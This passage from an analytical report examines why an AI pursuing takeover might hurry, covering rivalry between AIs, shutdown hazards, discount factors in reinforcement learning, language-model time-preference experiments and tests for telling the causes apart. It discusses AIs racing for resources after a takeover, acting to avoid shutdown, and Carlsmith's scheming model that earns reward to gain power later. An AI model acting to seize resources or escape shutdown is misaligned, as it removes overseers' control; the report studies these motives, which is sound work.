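| 10% | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 47.1% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 88.9% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 98.9% | 0.12% |

A dominant AI has much less reason to hurry than a small one, but it would have to be almost totally dominant to be patient by Greenblatt's standard. At this rate of growth, it would lose less than one part in a million by pausing for a month only if its rivals controlled less than about 1/120,000 of all resources.

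Christiano pointed out in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that moving a couple of days faster hardly increases what a society of AIs can obtain in the long run, but can win one of them a much larger share. He thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also lists impatience and an industrial race between AIs that fail to coordinate as separate exceptions.

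Whether a couple of days could matter so much depends on the kind of race. If one of the two AIs above paused for two days, it would lose less than 0.4% of its share. To lose a third, it would need a rival that doubled every two days. But Christiano was thinking of AIs that might be at war, where a small lead could decide who wins everything. A small lead could also be decisive if each galaxy belonged to whoever reached it first, since of two ships travelling at the same speed, the one that left slightly earlier would always win.

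Soares replied that he didn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, and suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If one AI could win quickly, its haste would be intense but brief. After winning, it would be as patient as the baseline unless it feared a new rival. Soares thinks it might, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another. If an equal rival had a 1% chance each month of appearing and taking half of everything, an AI that could prevent this by acting now would lose an expected 0.5% by waiting a month.

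Rivals may hurry even when they would all prefer to slow down. Suppose a month of testing would make whatever each AI ends up with 2% more valuable to it. The table shows the value to the first AI of what it gets, as a fraction of what getting everything without testing would be worth to it.

| | Rival tests | Rival doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| First AI tests | 0.510 | 0.481 |
| First AI doesn't test | 0.529 | 0.500 |

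Both AIs would be better off if both tested than if neither did. But each gets more by skipping the test, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off, and it arises even if neither AI cares about time.

An agreement to test for the same month would solve the problem if each AI could check that the other was keeping to it. A binding agreement to divide everything equally, however fast each AI grew, would also solve it. An AI with a strong time preference would still dislike the delay under either agreement.

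### Wanting a larger share for its own sake

The AIs in this race want resources, and care about their shares only because a larger share means more resources. An AI might instead have a positional goal, which depends on its share or rank relative to others. It might have learned such a goal from training in competitive games, where only the relative score matters.

During the race, the two kinds of AI may behave identically, since each loses nearly 6% if it pauses while its rival continues. But they respond differently when the total changes. If an accident permanently destroyed half of both AIs' resources, the AI that wanted resources would count this as a loss, while the positional AI would not, because it would still have half of what was left. The positional AI would even accept losing some of its own resources if its rival lost a larger fraction.

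A positional AI without rivals could be more patient than the baseline. It already has 100% of everything that anyone controls, and its share will still be 100% after distant galaxies have moved out of reach, so it loses nothing by waiting a month, provided no competitor appears in the meantime.

An AI may, however, compete with rivals that could never take anything from it. Imagine a distant civilisation that expands through its own part of the universe and never meets the AI. An AI that wanted resources could ignore this civilisation, but an AI that wanted the largest possible share of all the galaxies that anyone controls could not. Whether the second AI hurried would depend on when it measured its share. If it and the civilisation were the same size and both doubling every six months, a month's delay would reduce its share at that time by nearly 6%. A billion years later, when the speed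 of their ships had long limited the growth of both, the same early delay would have reduced its share by only about 1 part in 8 billion, ignoring the expansion of space.

Competing for rank creates a sharper incentive than competing for share. Suppose an AI's only goal is to be larger than its rival on a certain date, and both are still doubling in size every six months. If the AI pauses for a month, its rival grows by about 12% in that time, so the AI still wins if it starts with a bigger lead than that, but loses if it is only 10% ahead.

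## Decision procedures that favour the near term

An agent may also act hastily because of how it makes decisions, even if it values later outcomes as much as earlier ones and faces no danger or competition. Its training may have favoured quick rewards, or it may not look far enough ahead. Researchers have mostly studied such procedures in games, maths problems and questions about money, so applying their findings to an AI deciding whether to wait a month is an extrapolation.

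### Discount factors in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The total that training tries to maximise is called the return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after that, and so on:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If it is close to 0, only the next few rewards matter. If it is close to 1, later rewards count almost fully.

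Designers often choose a discount factor below 1 for reasons unrelated to impatience. In a task that never ends, undiscounted rewards can add up to infinity under many courses of action, so their totals can't be used to rank them. Discounting keeps the total finite and helps the standard algorithms settle on an answer. A lower factor can also help when data are scarce. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that an agent with an imperfect model of its environment may do better if it plans over a shorter period than the task lasts, because errors spread further when the factor is close to 1. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) showed that for several learning methods, lowering the factor is equivalent to adding a penalty that discourages a model from fitting limited data too closely.

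The factor applies to each step, so its effect in calendar time depends on how long a step lasts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an agent's effective horizon as the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction ε of its total weight. For a constant factor, this is

log ε / log γ

rounded up. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 1%, the effective horizon is 459 steps. That is less than eight minutes at one step a second, but about fifteen months at one step a day.

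A month contains about 2.6 million seconds. If an agent takes one step a second, a discount factor of 0.99 per step would multiply the value of a reward a month away by a number with over 11,000 zeros after the decimal point. Greenblatt's threshold is a loss of one millionth of the value over a month. If a month contains n steps, a discount factor γ matches that threshold when 1 − γⁿ is one in a million, so γ must be about 1/(1,000,000n) below 1.

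| Length of a step | Value lost in a month if γ = 0.99 | Gap between γ and 1 at Greenblatt's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | practically everything | 4 parts in 10 trillion |
| 1 hour | 99.9% | 1.4 parts in a billion |
| 1 day | 26% | 3 parts in 100 million |
| 1 month | 1% | 1 part in a million |

Nobody is likely to choose the factor in the first row by accident. It rounds to exactly 1 in the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning. So if an AI acted once a second and adopted its training factor as its own time preference, it would almost certainly be either far hastier than an AI at the threshold or perfectly patient.

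### What the trained system wants

A discount factor affects which behaviour training reinforces, but it doesn't determine what the trained system wants. Suppose designers use a discount factor of 0.99 to train a robot to collect coins, and it learns to take the shortest route. The robot may want coins as soon as possible, or it may want coins regardless of when it gets them and take short routes only out of habit. Its behaviour in training would be the same in either case, but in the second it would have no reason to gamble to avoid a month's delay.

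The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), draws a similar distinction between the period over which training pushes a model to optimise, which he calls the "incentivized episode", and the period the model comes to care about. A model could learn a goal that extends beyond the incentivized episode, since goals may not come with time limits by default. For example, a robot that wants coins might also want those it could collect next year.

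Carlsmith's main counterargument is that training would penalise such a goal whenever it led the model to give up reward within the episode for something later. Developers could also create situations that tempt the model to do this, and train the behaviour away. This would work poorly against a model that deliberately earned high reward to gain power later. We can also infer little from the penalty about how a model would compare two dates outside the episode. If every episode lasts an hour, training never directly tests whether the model would rather have something next month or next year.

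It can be hard to tell how long the incentivised episode is. Carlsmith cites a 2020 study by Krueger and colleagues in which a supposedly short-sighted training method led very simple agents to optimise across episodes. He also thinks a model is more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode if developers train it on long tasks, such as making money for a company over the next year.

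A model might also measure time differently from people. Carlsmith notes that "model time" need not match calendar time. An AI that discounted by its own steps would lose nothing if its developer switched it off for a month and then restarted it, because it would take no steps in between. It might lose a lot if it had to keep running while it waited that month.

### How language models learn to be brief

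According to *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), developers had not normally used discount rates when training language models on human feedback. The paper suggests that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, may need discount rates because these models can produce very long answers even to simple sums.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on maths problems. Without discounting, a correct answer earns the same reward however long the reasoning. The team instead multiplied the reward for correctness by γᴷ, where K is the number of tokens of reasoning. On school maths problems, this shortened one model's answers by 22% and another's by 13%, with almost no change in accuracy.

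They also proved that if γ is close enough to 1, the best strategy puts accuracy first and uses length only to choose between equally accurate strategies. With a lower factor, the model may give up accuracy to save tokens. Suppose a model can solve 90% of problems with 1,000 tokens of reasoning or 80% with 200. The longer method earns more if

0.9 × γ¹⁰⁰⁰ > 0.8 × γ²⁰⁰

which requires γ to be above about 0.99985. Training with a factor of 0.999 would therefore favour the less accurate method.

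Ayoub and colleagues note that a small penalty for each token is equivalent to discounting in this setting. In practice, the two can still have different side effects. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a penalty may teach a model to stop before it has solved the problem. Discounting is less likely to cause this, but it can give too little weight to a correct answer at the end of a long argument.

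In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), researchers lowered the discount factor on the reward for correct answers and found that their model quickly abandoned approaches that didn't seem to lead straight to a solution. They suggest that only the last steps before the answer received much reward, so training undervalued the earlier steps that made the answer possible. The model performed worse as a result. Its reasoning became hasty, but the experiment doesn't show that the model preferred to have correct answers sooner.

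Limits on length can have a similar effect without any discounting. Ayoub and colleagues capped answers at between 786 and 4,096 tokens, depending on the problems. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* reports that models' reasoning grew during training until it often exceeded their length limit, which then acted as a hidden penalty on length. It also describes a reward that favoured short answers only when they were correct. Among wrong answers, the reward penalised short ones more, to encourage the model to keep thinking when it was unsure.

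All these methods reward brevity within a single answer, so they don't directly train a model to prefer starting a project this month over next month. The experiments also used fairly small open models, and larger developers may train their models differently.

### What language models choose

Researchers have tried to measure models' time preferences by asking them about money. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and various sums up to five years later. A hyperbolic curve fitted its answers closely, and across several models, the hyperbolic fit was better for larger models. The answers might reflect a preference, or they might reproduce patterns in the models' training text, which includes a great deal about how people discount. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model explained its answers by describing how people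 often discount hyperbolically.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) tested small Qwen models on a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money now and money later. The models discounted three to eight times less steeply than people. At those rates, $100 in thirty days would be worth about $88 to $95 today to the models, compared with $72 to people.

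This apparent patience disappeared in a closer test, in which the researchers raised the later sum until the model agreed to wait. One model, which reasoned in writing before each answer, still chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing inflation as a reason. In other cases, a model argued for taking the money now but then chose to wait.

The team also gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some prompts gave a time horizon of one to five years, so only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 always chose the smaller sum then, but one small Qwen model did so only about half the time, mostly because it picked whichever option came first. When the prompt gave no horizon, Opus 4.7 chose the later sum 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 88% of the time.

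These choices don't show that the larger models are patient by Greenblatt's standard. Any agent with a discount rate below about 16% a year would wait the extra nine and a half years for five times as much money, and that rate is more than 10,000 times the threshold. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models it tested did not respond to delays and rewards as regularly as discounting predicts. So there is little evidence yet that these models have a stable time preference, and none that they would take a large risk to avoid a month's delay.

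### Looking only a few steps ahead

An agent with no time preference may still miss a later reward because it doesn't plan far enough ahead. A chess program that searches only a few moves ahead may take a pawn even though this will lose the game twenty moves later. The program may value a win in fifty moves as much as a win in twenty, but it evaluates each move using only the positions its search reaches.

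*Human irrationality* (2021) models this kind of short-sightedness separately from a low discount factor. One simulated person discounts steeply, while another plans only a fixed number of steps ahead and counts every reward within them equally. Suppose each can have either 1 unit after two steps or 100 units after twelve. A planner that looks ten steps ahead takes the 1 unit because it doesn't consider anything after the tenth step. An agent with a discount factor of 0.6 also takes it, because it values the 1 unit at 0.36 and the 100 units at only 0.22. If the later reward rose to 1,000 units, the discounter would wait for it, but the planner would still take the 1 unit.

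A planner can partly make up for a short search by estimating how good its position will be when the search stops. Chess programs do this by scoring the pieces and their positions. A program with an accurate estimate can play well without searching further, but if the estimate ignores everything beyond the search, the program will neglect preparations that take longer to produce a benefit.

If a project would bring benefits immediately, an AI that looked only a year ahead and valued nothing later would mind a month's delay as much as an agent with a year left before its horizon. But it would have no reason to start a project whose first benefits were ten years away. Short look-ahead can also make an agent put off a reward forever, as in the example from Lattimore and Hutter. They note that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth but rarely behave this badly, presumably because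 few games offer rewards that keep growing the longer a player waits.

The planner may also change its plans as new events come into view. In *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), economic agents forecast a fixed number of periods, assume conditions stay the same afterwards, and plan again in the next period. They are time-inconsistent only because they can't foresee everything, not because they give special weight to the present.

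### Blurred forecasts

An agent may look far ahead but forecast distant events less accurately than near ones. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) presents a model in which perfectly patient agents choose as if they discounted the future, because they rely less on uncertain forecasts and more on what they would have expected without them.

Suppose an agent expects an average event to be worth zero, and the values of events vary around that average with variance v. Its forecasts are right on average, but the variance of their errors grows by s for each year they look ahead. By Bayes' rule, its best estimate of an event t years away is

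forecast × v / (v + st) = forecast / [1 + (s/v)t]

This has the same form as hyperbolic discounting. If s/v is 0.1, the agent reduces its forecast by 0.8% for an event a month away and by half for an event ten years away. It reduces forecasts of good and bad events alike, and only because it is unsure how good or bad they will be.

However, this kind of discounting might not make an AI hurry a whole project. If the AI knows that waiting would bring the same results a month later, it can use one forecast for both dates, and the uncertainty gives it no reason to prefer the earlier date. It would favour the earlier date only if it forecast the two results separately and trusted the later forecast less.

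### Maximising reward per hour

Some agents hurry because they judge their choices by how much they achieve in a given time. Imagine a go player who starts a new game as soon as the last one ends. If she plays slowly, each game takes an hour and she wins 70% of them, which gives her 0.7 wins an hour. If she plays quickly, each game takes 20 minutes and she wins 60%, which gives her 1.8 wins an hour. If she wants to win as many games an hour as possible, she should play quickly, even though this makes her more likely to lose each game.

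The result depends on how much she minds losing. If each loss cancels a win, slow play gives her a net score of 0.4 an hour and quick play 0.6, so quick play is still better. If quick play won only 55% of games, she would still win more games an hour by playing quickly, but her net score would fall to 0.3, so she should slow down.

The player hurries only because the 40 minutes she saves are enough for two more quick games, though someone who watched a single game might think she was impatient. If the coffee shop allowed her only one game a day, she would play it slowly.

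*Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a similar objective, average reward, as an alternative to the discounted return. An agent with this objective tries to maximise its average reward per step over an unlimited future. A single month's delay doesn't change that average, so the agent would accept no risk to avoid it. But repeated delays can lower it. If an AI completed one project a year and then began the next, an extra month of testing for every project would reduce its output by a thirteenth, so it would accept up to a 1 in 13 chance of failure in each project to avoid the extra testing. Such an AI might rush every project and yet be indifferent to a one-time delay that made them all start a month late.

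Maximising a long-run average can also lead to endless preparation. Suppose the go player can take a week off for lessons, and each week of lessons turns 1% of her remaining losses into wins. Another week always improves her chances in every later game, and the week off doesn't change her long-run average. If she followed this reasoning every week, she would never play again. Discounting would eventually make her stop taking lessons, because each week helps less than the one before.

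### What more computation changes

A chess program that misses a winning sacrifice when it looks four moves ahead may find it when it looks eight moves ahead. More computing power or a better search method makes the program act less short-sightedly without changing its goal. Better forecasts should have a similar effect in Gabaix and Laibson's model. According to an earlier abstract of their paper, in the programme for the 2018 American Economic Association session *The Demand for Commitment Devices*, agents discount less if they have relevant experience or more time to think, and more if they are too distracted to think carefully.

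Letting a language model reason before it answers doesn't necessarily make it a better planner. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues let their larger Qwen model do this, the number of questions on which it would wait for some later sum rose from 8 to 12 out of 27. The smaller model became more biased towards the present, because it mostly repeated reasons to take the money now.

An AI that truly preferred earlier rewards would still act hastily even if it planned perfectly. More computing power could help it predict the next century in detail, but wouldn't make it care more about what happened then.

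## How to tell the sources of haste apart

An agent's refusal to wait a month shows that it expects to lose more by waiting than it would gain, but not why. Impatience, an approaching deadline and fear of shutdown could all lead to the same refusal. To tell them apart, an observer has to see how the agent's choices change when its circumstances change. The ideas behind the tests below come from economics, biology and machine learning, but applying them to an AI deciding when to act is this report's own inference.

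### Why one choice is not enough

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, reduce many decisions about timing, from when an animal should start to breed to when a person should retire, to a single comparison. Let R(t) be the size of a reward if the agent collects it at time t, and G(t) the weight the agent gives to a reward at that time. The agent wants to make

R(t) × G(t)

as large as possible. If R grows at a proportional rate g and G falls at a rate r, the product grows at the rate g − r. The agent should therefore wait while the reward grows faster than the agent discounts it, and collect when the two rates are equal. The stopping rule for an AI with one attempt at its goal, P′(t)/P(t) = h, is a case of this, with the chance of success as the reward and the hazard as the discount rate.

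The choice depends only on g − r, so an observer can't infer either rate from the choice alone. Slower growth has the same effect as faster discounting. For example, an agent that discounts at 5% a year will wait for a reward growing at 8%, and an agent that discounts at 1% will wait for a reward growing at 4%, because the difference is 3 percentage points in both cases.

In one of Tannira and Bettencourt's examples, a reward grows by one unit a year, from 15 units in year 15 to 20 in year 20 and 25 in year 25. The agent always discounts at a continuous rate of 5% a year, so it will wait five years only for a reward at least 28% larger. It waits in year 15, when five more years would add a third to the reward, but takes the reward in year 20, when they would add only a quarter. An observer who thought that waiting would still add a third would wrongly conclude that the agent had become less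 patient and now discounted at over 5.7% a year.

Risk can have the same effect. If a reward grows at an average rate g but fluctuates with volatility σ, an agent with risk aversion η treats it as if it grew at only

g − ησ²/2

Suppose a reward's growth rate starts at 10% a year and declines in proportion to e^(−t/10), and its volatility is 20%. An agent that discounts at 4% a year and doesn't mind risk will collect after about nine years and two months. An agent that doesn't discount but has a risk aversion of 2 will collect at the same time, because its penalty for volatility is also 4% a year. Only a change in the reward would tell them apart. If the reward stopped fluctuating, the risk-averse agent would wait for as long as the reward kept growing, while the impatient one would still collect on its original date.

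This also complicates the principle that an agent with a true time preference discounts every good at the same rate. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that food spoils while money can earn interest, so someone with a single discount rate will seem to discount food more steeply. Dread can make someone seem to discount losses less steeply than they do. If they discount at 5% a year, but each year of dreading a loss is as bad as 2.5% of the loss itself, they will treat a short postponement as if they discounted at only 2.5%. Different measured rates are therefore evidence against a single time preference only if the observer has allowed for spoilage, growth and dread.

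### Four agents that lose 1% in a month

Suppose each of four agents would lose 1% of what it could obtain if its whole project started a month late. If failure is worth nothing to them, they would all accept a 1% risk of total failure to avoid the delay. The first has a constant time preference of 1% a month. The second doesn't discount, but has a horizon 100 months away. The third faces a known hazard of 1% a month, which success would remove. The fourth also faces a hazard that success would remove, but doesn't know its size. Its beliefs follow the gamma distribution from the section on hazards, with a = 0.5 and b = 50 months, so it expects a hazard of a/b, or 1% a month.

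Today they make the same choices about a month's delay. The table shows what they choose if an observer repeats the offer fifty months later, and then again after removing any hazard.

| Agent | Loss from a month's delay today | Loss 50 months later | Loss 50 months later, with no hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant time preference | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Fixed horizon | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Known hazard | 1% | 1% | 1 in 60 billion |
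| Unknown hazard | 1% | 0.5% | 1 in 60 billion |

The agent with a horizon now has fifty months left, so a month is twice as large a share of its remaining time as before. The agent with an unknown hazard has survived for fifty months and now expects a hazard of 0.5/(50 + 50), or 0.5% a month. Removing the hazard separates the time preference from the known hazard, but repeating the offer doesn't.

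The observer would also have to wait, because after one month the losses of the agent with a horizon and the agent with an unknown hazard would be nearly the same, at 1.01% and 0.98%. Even after a year they would be about 1.14% and 0.81%, and the observer would have to measure the agents' attitudes to small risks very precisely to notice the difference.

A quicker method is to ask the agents today how much they would lose from a one-month delay that began fifty months from now. All four would correctly predict the figures in the table's third column. A hyperbolic discounter that can't bind itself would predict wrongly. The one in the earlier example, which loses 0.35% from a month's delay today, would now accept a risk of only about 0.07% to avoid the same delay in fifty months, but would accept 0.35% when the date arrived. To identify this kind of impatience, an observer has to ask in advance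 and again at the time, because a hyperbolic discounter and an agent with an unknown hazard can give exactly the same answers in a single interview.

### Changing one thing at a time

Each of the other tests removes one possible reason for haste and leaves the rest in place. The tests should delay the agent's whole project, because delaying a loan or a single payment would reveal only its marginal discount rate. Nobody could safely offer a real takeover as the prize, so the tests would have to use smaller projects, and an AI might hurry those for different reasons.

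Guaranteeing the agent's survival removes haste that comes from a hazard, but only as far as the agent believes the guarantee. If the agent with a known hazard thinks the guarantee is 90% likely to hold, it still loses 0.1% from a month's delay, a thousand times Greenblatt's threshold. It would have to be more than 99.99% sure to fall below that threshold. Haste that shrinks without disappearing could mean that the agent distrusts the guarantee or that it is also impatient. An observer could find out which by strengthening the guarantee, which would reduce the haste further only if distrust were responsible.

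A guarantee would also calm an AI that valued survival for its own sake. To distinguish this AI from one that needed to survive only to reach its goal, the observer could promise that a successor would replace the AI and complete the project equally well. Only the AI that valued survival for its own sake would keep hurrying.

Delaying every rival by the same amount removes haste caused by competition, and preserving something that is perishing removes the haste of an AI that cares about it. Neither change makes an AI with a time preference less hasty.

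An observer can learn how the four agents treat long delays by asking each how much larger the project's benefits would have to be to make up for starting a century late. The agent with a constant time preference would want about 170,000 times as much. So would the agent with a known hazard, if the danger lasted throughout the wait. The agent with an unknown hazard would want only five times as much, because it thinks it has a one in five chance of surviving that long. The agent with a horizon would refuse any offer. These differences are much easier to measure than a gradual change in the loss from one month's delay.

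A refusal can mislead, however, because an agent with bounded utility may already be close to its maximum and have no use for a project five times as large. The observer can avoid this by offering a higher chance of success instead of a larger prize, since the expected utility of a given prize is proportional to the chance of getting it.

Another test separates the time at which the agent acts from the time at which it benefits. If the benefits will start in a month whether the agent acts today or at the end of the month, an agent with a time preference or a horizon loses nothing by waiting, but an agent facing a hazard may lose its chance to act. If the agent acts today but the benefits start a month late, the agents with a time preference or a horizon each lose 1%. The agents facing a removable hazard lose only the baseline, because acting has already made them safe.

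Letting an agent plan further ahead helps show whether it neglects later rewards because it doesn't look far enough ahead. If so, it should become less hasty, though more planning can also reveal a real reason to hurry, such as a shutdown date it had overlooked.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, show why it is hard to measure planning from choices alone. They fitted a decision model to the choices of three language models in games of up to five rounds. In the decision model, δ is the weight on the next round relative to the present one, and ω is the probability that the player considers only the current round. If δ is zero, the player acts as if it never looked ahead. Even at higher values, several combinations of δ and ω may explain the same choices, so the researchers estimate both together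 instead of assuming that one of them is responsible.

Changing the size of the later reward can help distinguish steep discounting from short-sighted planning. Suppose a player can have 1 unit now or 2 in the next round. A discounter with δ at 0.4 and perfect planning always takes the 1, while a short-sighted player with δ at 1 and ω at 0.6 takes it in 60% of cases. If the later reward rises to 3, the discounter always waits, because 0.4 × 3 is more than 1, but the short-sighted player still takes the 1 in 60% of cases. Real choices are noisier, and Abels and colleagues also allow for random errors and a tendency to repeat earlier moves.

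The table summarizes the tests. "Gone" means the loss from a month's delay falls to the patient baseline. The table assumes that success removes the hazard, that the agent believes any promises made to it, and that the agent has only one reason for haste.

| Source of haste | Same offer later | Survival guaranteed | Rivals delayed too | Perishing thing preserved | Larger reward later | Late action, benefits on time | More planning |
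|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant time preference | same | same | same | same | waits if large enough | no loss | same |
| Hyperbolic time preference | same, but predicted less | same | same | same | long waits fairly cheap | no loss | same |
| Fixed horizon | rises | same | same | same | waits only if before horizon | no loss | same |
| Perishing object | depends on rate of loss | same | same | gone | waits if it replaces what perished | no loss | same |
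| Known hazard | same | gone | same | same | waits if large enough | still loses | same |
| Unknown hazard | falls | gone | same | same | long waits fairly cheap | still loses | same |
| Rivalry | depends on the race | same | gone | same | waits if it covers the lost share | loses if rivals can use the time | same |
| Short look-ahead | same | same | same | same | waits only if within view | no loss | falls |

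### Sources that remain hard to separate

A hazard that success would not remove looks much more like impatience. Suppose an agent must survive to enjoy the benefits and faces the same 1% monthly hazard before and after it succeeds. Like an agent with a time preference, it gains nothing by acting earlier if the benefits start on the same date either way. Both agents also demand the same reward for waiting a century. They respond differently only if someone can change the hazard. An AI that knows it will be retired in 100 months, and can't prevent this by succeeding, behaves like one with a 100-month horizon until someone offers to keep it running.

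The guarantee against shutdown is also needed to tell an AI facing an unknown hazard from Miller and Yampolskiy's hyperbolic AI, which has tied its discount weights to fixed dates. Both AIs become more patient over time and correctly predict that they will. The most informative test is therefore one of the hardest to carry out, because the AI has to trust the people who could otherwise shut it down.

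An agent that looks only a year ahead acts like one that cares equally about the next twelve months and not at all about anything later. With more planning, the first agent would wait for a large reward two years away, while the second would still ignore it. But an observer who can't increase the agent's planning, or can't tell whether extra computation has improved it, can't distinguish the two.

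Real agents may have several reasons for haste at once. Tannira and Bettencourt note that the components of a discount rate add up, so removing one can show how much it contributed. If an agent discounts a reward by 1% for a month's delay, and a fully credible guarantee against the hazard reduces this to 0.4%, the hazard accounted for about 0.6 percentage points.

When one reason for haste grows as another shrinks, an observer can also miss both changes. Suppose an agent has a horizon 200 months away and faces an unknown hazard with a = 0.25 and b = 50 months. At first, the horizon and the hazard each add about 0.5% to the agent's loss from a month's delay, for a total of about 1%. Fifty months later, the horizon adds 0.67% and the hazard 0.25%, for a total of about 0.92%. An observer who only repeated the offer would see almost no change and might mistake this agent for one with a constant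 time preference.

### How researchers have measured discounting in language models

Experiments on language models have mostly used the simplest design, a choice between some money now and more money later. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Intertemporal Preferences?*, found that GPT-3.5 always preferred the earlier reward, and that GPT-4 discounted considerably more steeply than people. *LLM economicus?* (2024) used sums of up to $1,000 and delays of between one month and fifty years. It modelled the value today of a sum x that arrives after a delay d as

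x / (1 + kd)

where a higher k means steeper discounting. Every model it tested discounted more steeply than people.

Later results are less uniform. In 2026, Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested small Qwen models that had values of k below 0.005 per day on a standard questionnaire, compared with about 0.013 for people. The same models seemed far less patient when the researchers varied the later sum. The models, prompts and human comparisons differ so much between studies that the results are not good evidence of a trend towards patience.

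*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and co-authors, offered models a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after one to sixty months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum at which a model was indifferent, and divided $1,000 by that sum to get the weight the model gave to money at that delay. A model that needed $2,000 in a year to match $1,000 now would give money a year away a weight of one half. The researchers fitted exponential and hyperbolic curves to these weights and compared the average errors. The hyperbola fitted GPT-4o closely, and it fitted larger models better than smaller ones.

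The team excluded models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve, so the published comparison leaves out the models that discounting describes worst. This exclusion could matter, since *Sparks of Rationality* reports irregular answers even from several models that reasoned first. If a model doesn't become more willing to wait as the extra money increases, no discount rate describes its choices well.

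*EconEvals* (2025) asks a model to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, and to explain the decision. It repeats each question twenty times, reversing the order of the options in half of them, and calculates an implied yearly interest rate only if the choices are consistent enough. As a useful check, it also runs separate trials that tell the model which interest rate to use. A model that can't follow a stated rate may be making mistakes in its other answers too, so those answers would be poor evidence of what it prefers.

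Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, went further and altered the internal activity of Qwen3-32B, with its written reasoning switched off. The prompt described a choice between one sum now and another after a delay, and ended, "What should I choose? Answer in just a few words." The delays ranged from one hour to ten years, and the later sum was between one and a hundred times the earlier one. With eight scales of payment, this came to 768 questions.

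The researchers looked for a direction in the model's activity that distinguished short-term from long-term answers. They recorded the activity while the model processed both kinds of answer to 400 questions unrelated to this task, then subtracted the average for short-term answers from the average for long-term ones. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activity as it answered made it more willing to wait, and subtracting it made it less willing. The table gives results for one layer of the model. The last column, which is not from the paper, shows roughly how fast value would have to fall each year for an exponential discounter to need the same average multiple over these delays.

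| Change to the model's activity | Average multiple needed to wait | Share choosing the later sum | Equivalent constant yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly towards the short term | 8.34 | 36% | 70% |
| None | 2.67 | 55% | 42% |
| Strongly towards the long term | 1.12 | 80% | 6% |

The figure of 8.34 is an underestimate, because the short-term version refused even a hundred times as much money in ten years. Changes of the same size in random directions had smaller effects, which didn't consistently match the direction of the change. Mráz and Shenk found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with random sampling of the model's answers.

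Taken literally, the results imply that even the most patient version would discount about 5,000 times faster than an AI at Greenblatt's threshold. But the experiment couldn't have detected patience close to the threshold. The smallest increase it offered was 1%, which over ten years is about 0.1% a year, or some 80 times the threshold rate. An agent at the threshold would wait ten years for $100 if offered only about one cent more.

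### Imitation, misreporting and mixed causes

These results are hard to interpret because the questions in both *EconEvals* and Mráz and Shenk's experiment have the model advise or choose for a user. A good adviser would take into account that the user might die, need the money urgently or never be paid. The measured rate could reflect the model's beliefs about people's circumstances, and the model might apply a very different rate to a project of its own.

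A model may also copy the choices that people describe in its training text. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, a model chose between different amounts in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. It took the earlier payment at 17 cents or more and switched to the later one at 16 cents. At a constant rate, this would mean that value fell by 94% to 98% a year. The model's explanation was that "humans tend to value" the smaller, earlier rewards less as the difference increases. We would expect this explanation if the model were reproducing an account of human behaviour, although it may not be the real cause of the model's choice.

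Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, provide broader evidence that fits this explanation. They gave prominent language models experiments designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about preferences, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers, whereas in tasks about beliefs, advanced large models often gave rational ones. *Utility Engineering* found that a hyperbola fit larger models better than smaller ones, which could be part of the same pattern. The paper concludes that these larger models put considerable weight on the future, because a hyperbola declines slowly at long delays. But it measured delays of only up to five years, and a model that had become better at imitating people would produce the same curve.

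Even if the answers were sincere, a hyperbola wouldn't reveal their cause, since an unknown hazard or blurred forecasts can produce the same curve. So could a distorted sense of time. *The Other Mind* (2026) found that larger language models judge years as if the differences between them shrank logarithmically with distance from a reference point. If a model perceived a delay t as ln(1 + αt), for some constant α, and discounted perceived time at a constant rate ρ, its weights would be

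e^(−ρ × ln(1 + αt)) = (1 + αt)^(−ρ)

This is a hyperbola when ρ is 1. The study used judgments of similarity between years rather than choices about rewards, so it only suggests that such a distortion is possible.

Some of these explanations imply beliefs that an observer could check. If the small Qwen models discounted only because they doubted that the money would arrive, a k of 0.005 per day would mean they gave a payment promised in a year's time a 35% chance of arriving. An observer could ask them how likely payment was, or state in the prompt that it was certain. If the assurance didn't change their choices, doubt about payment would be an unlikely explanation.

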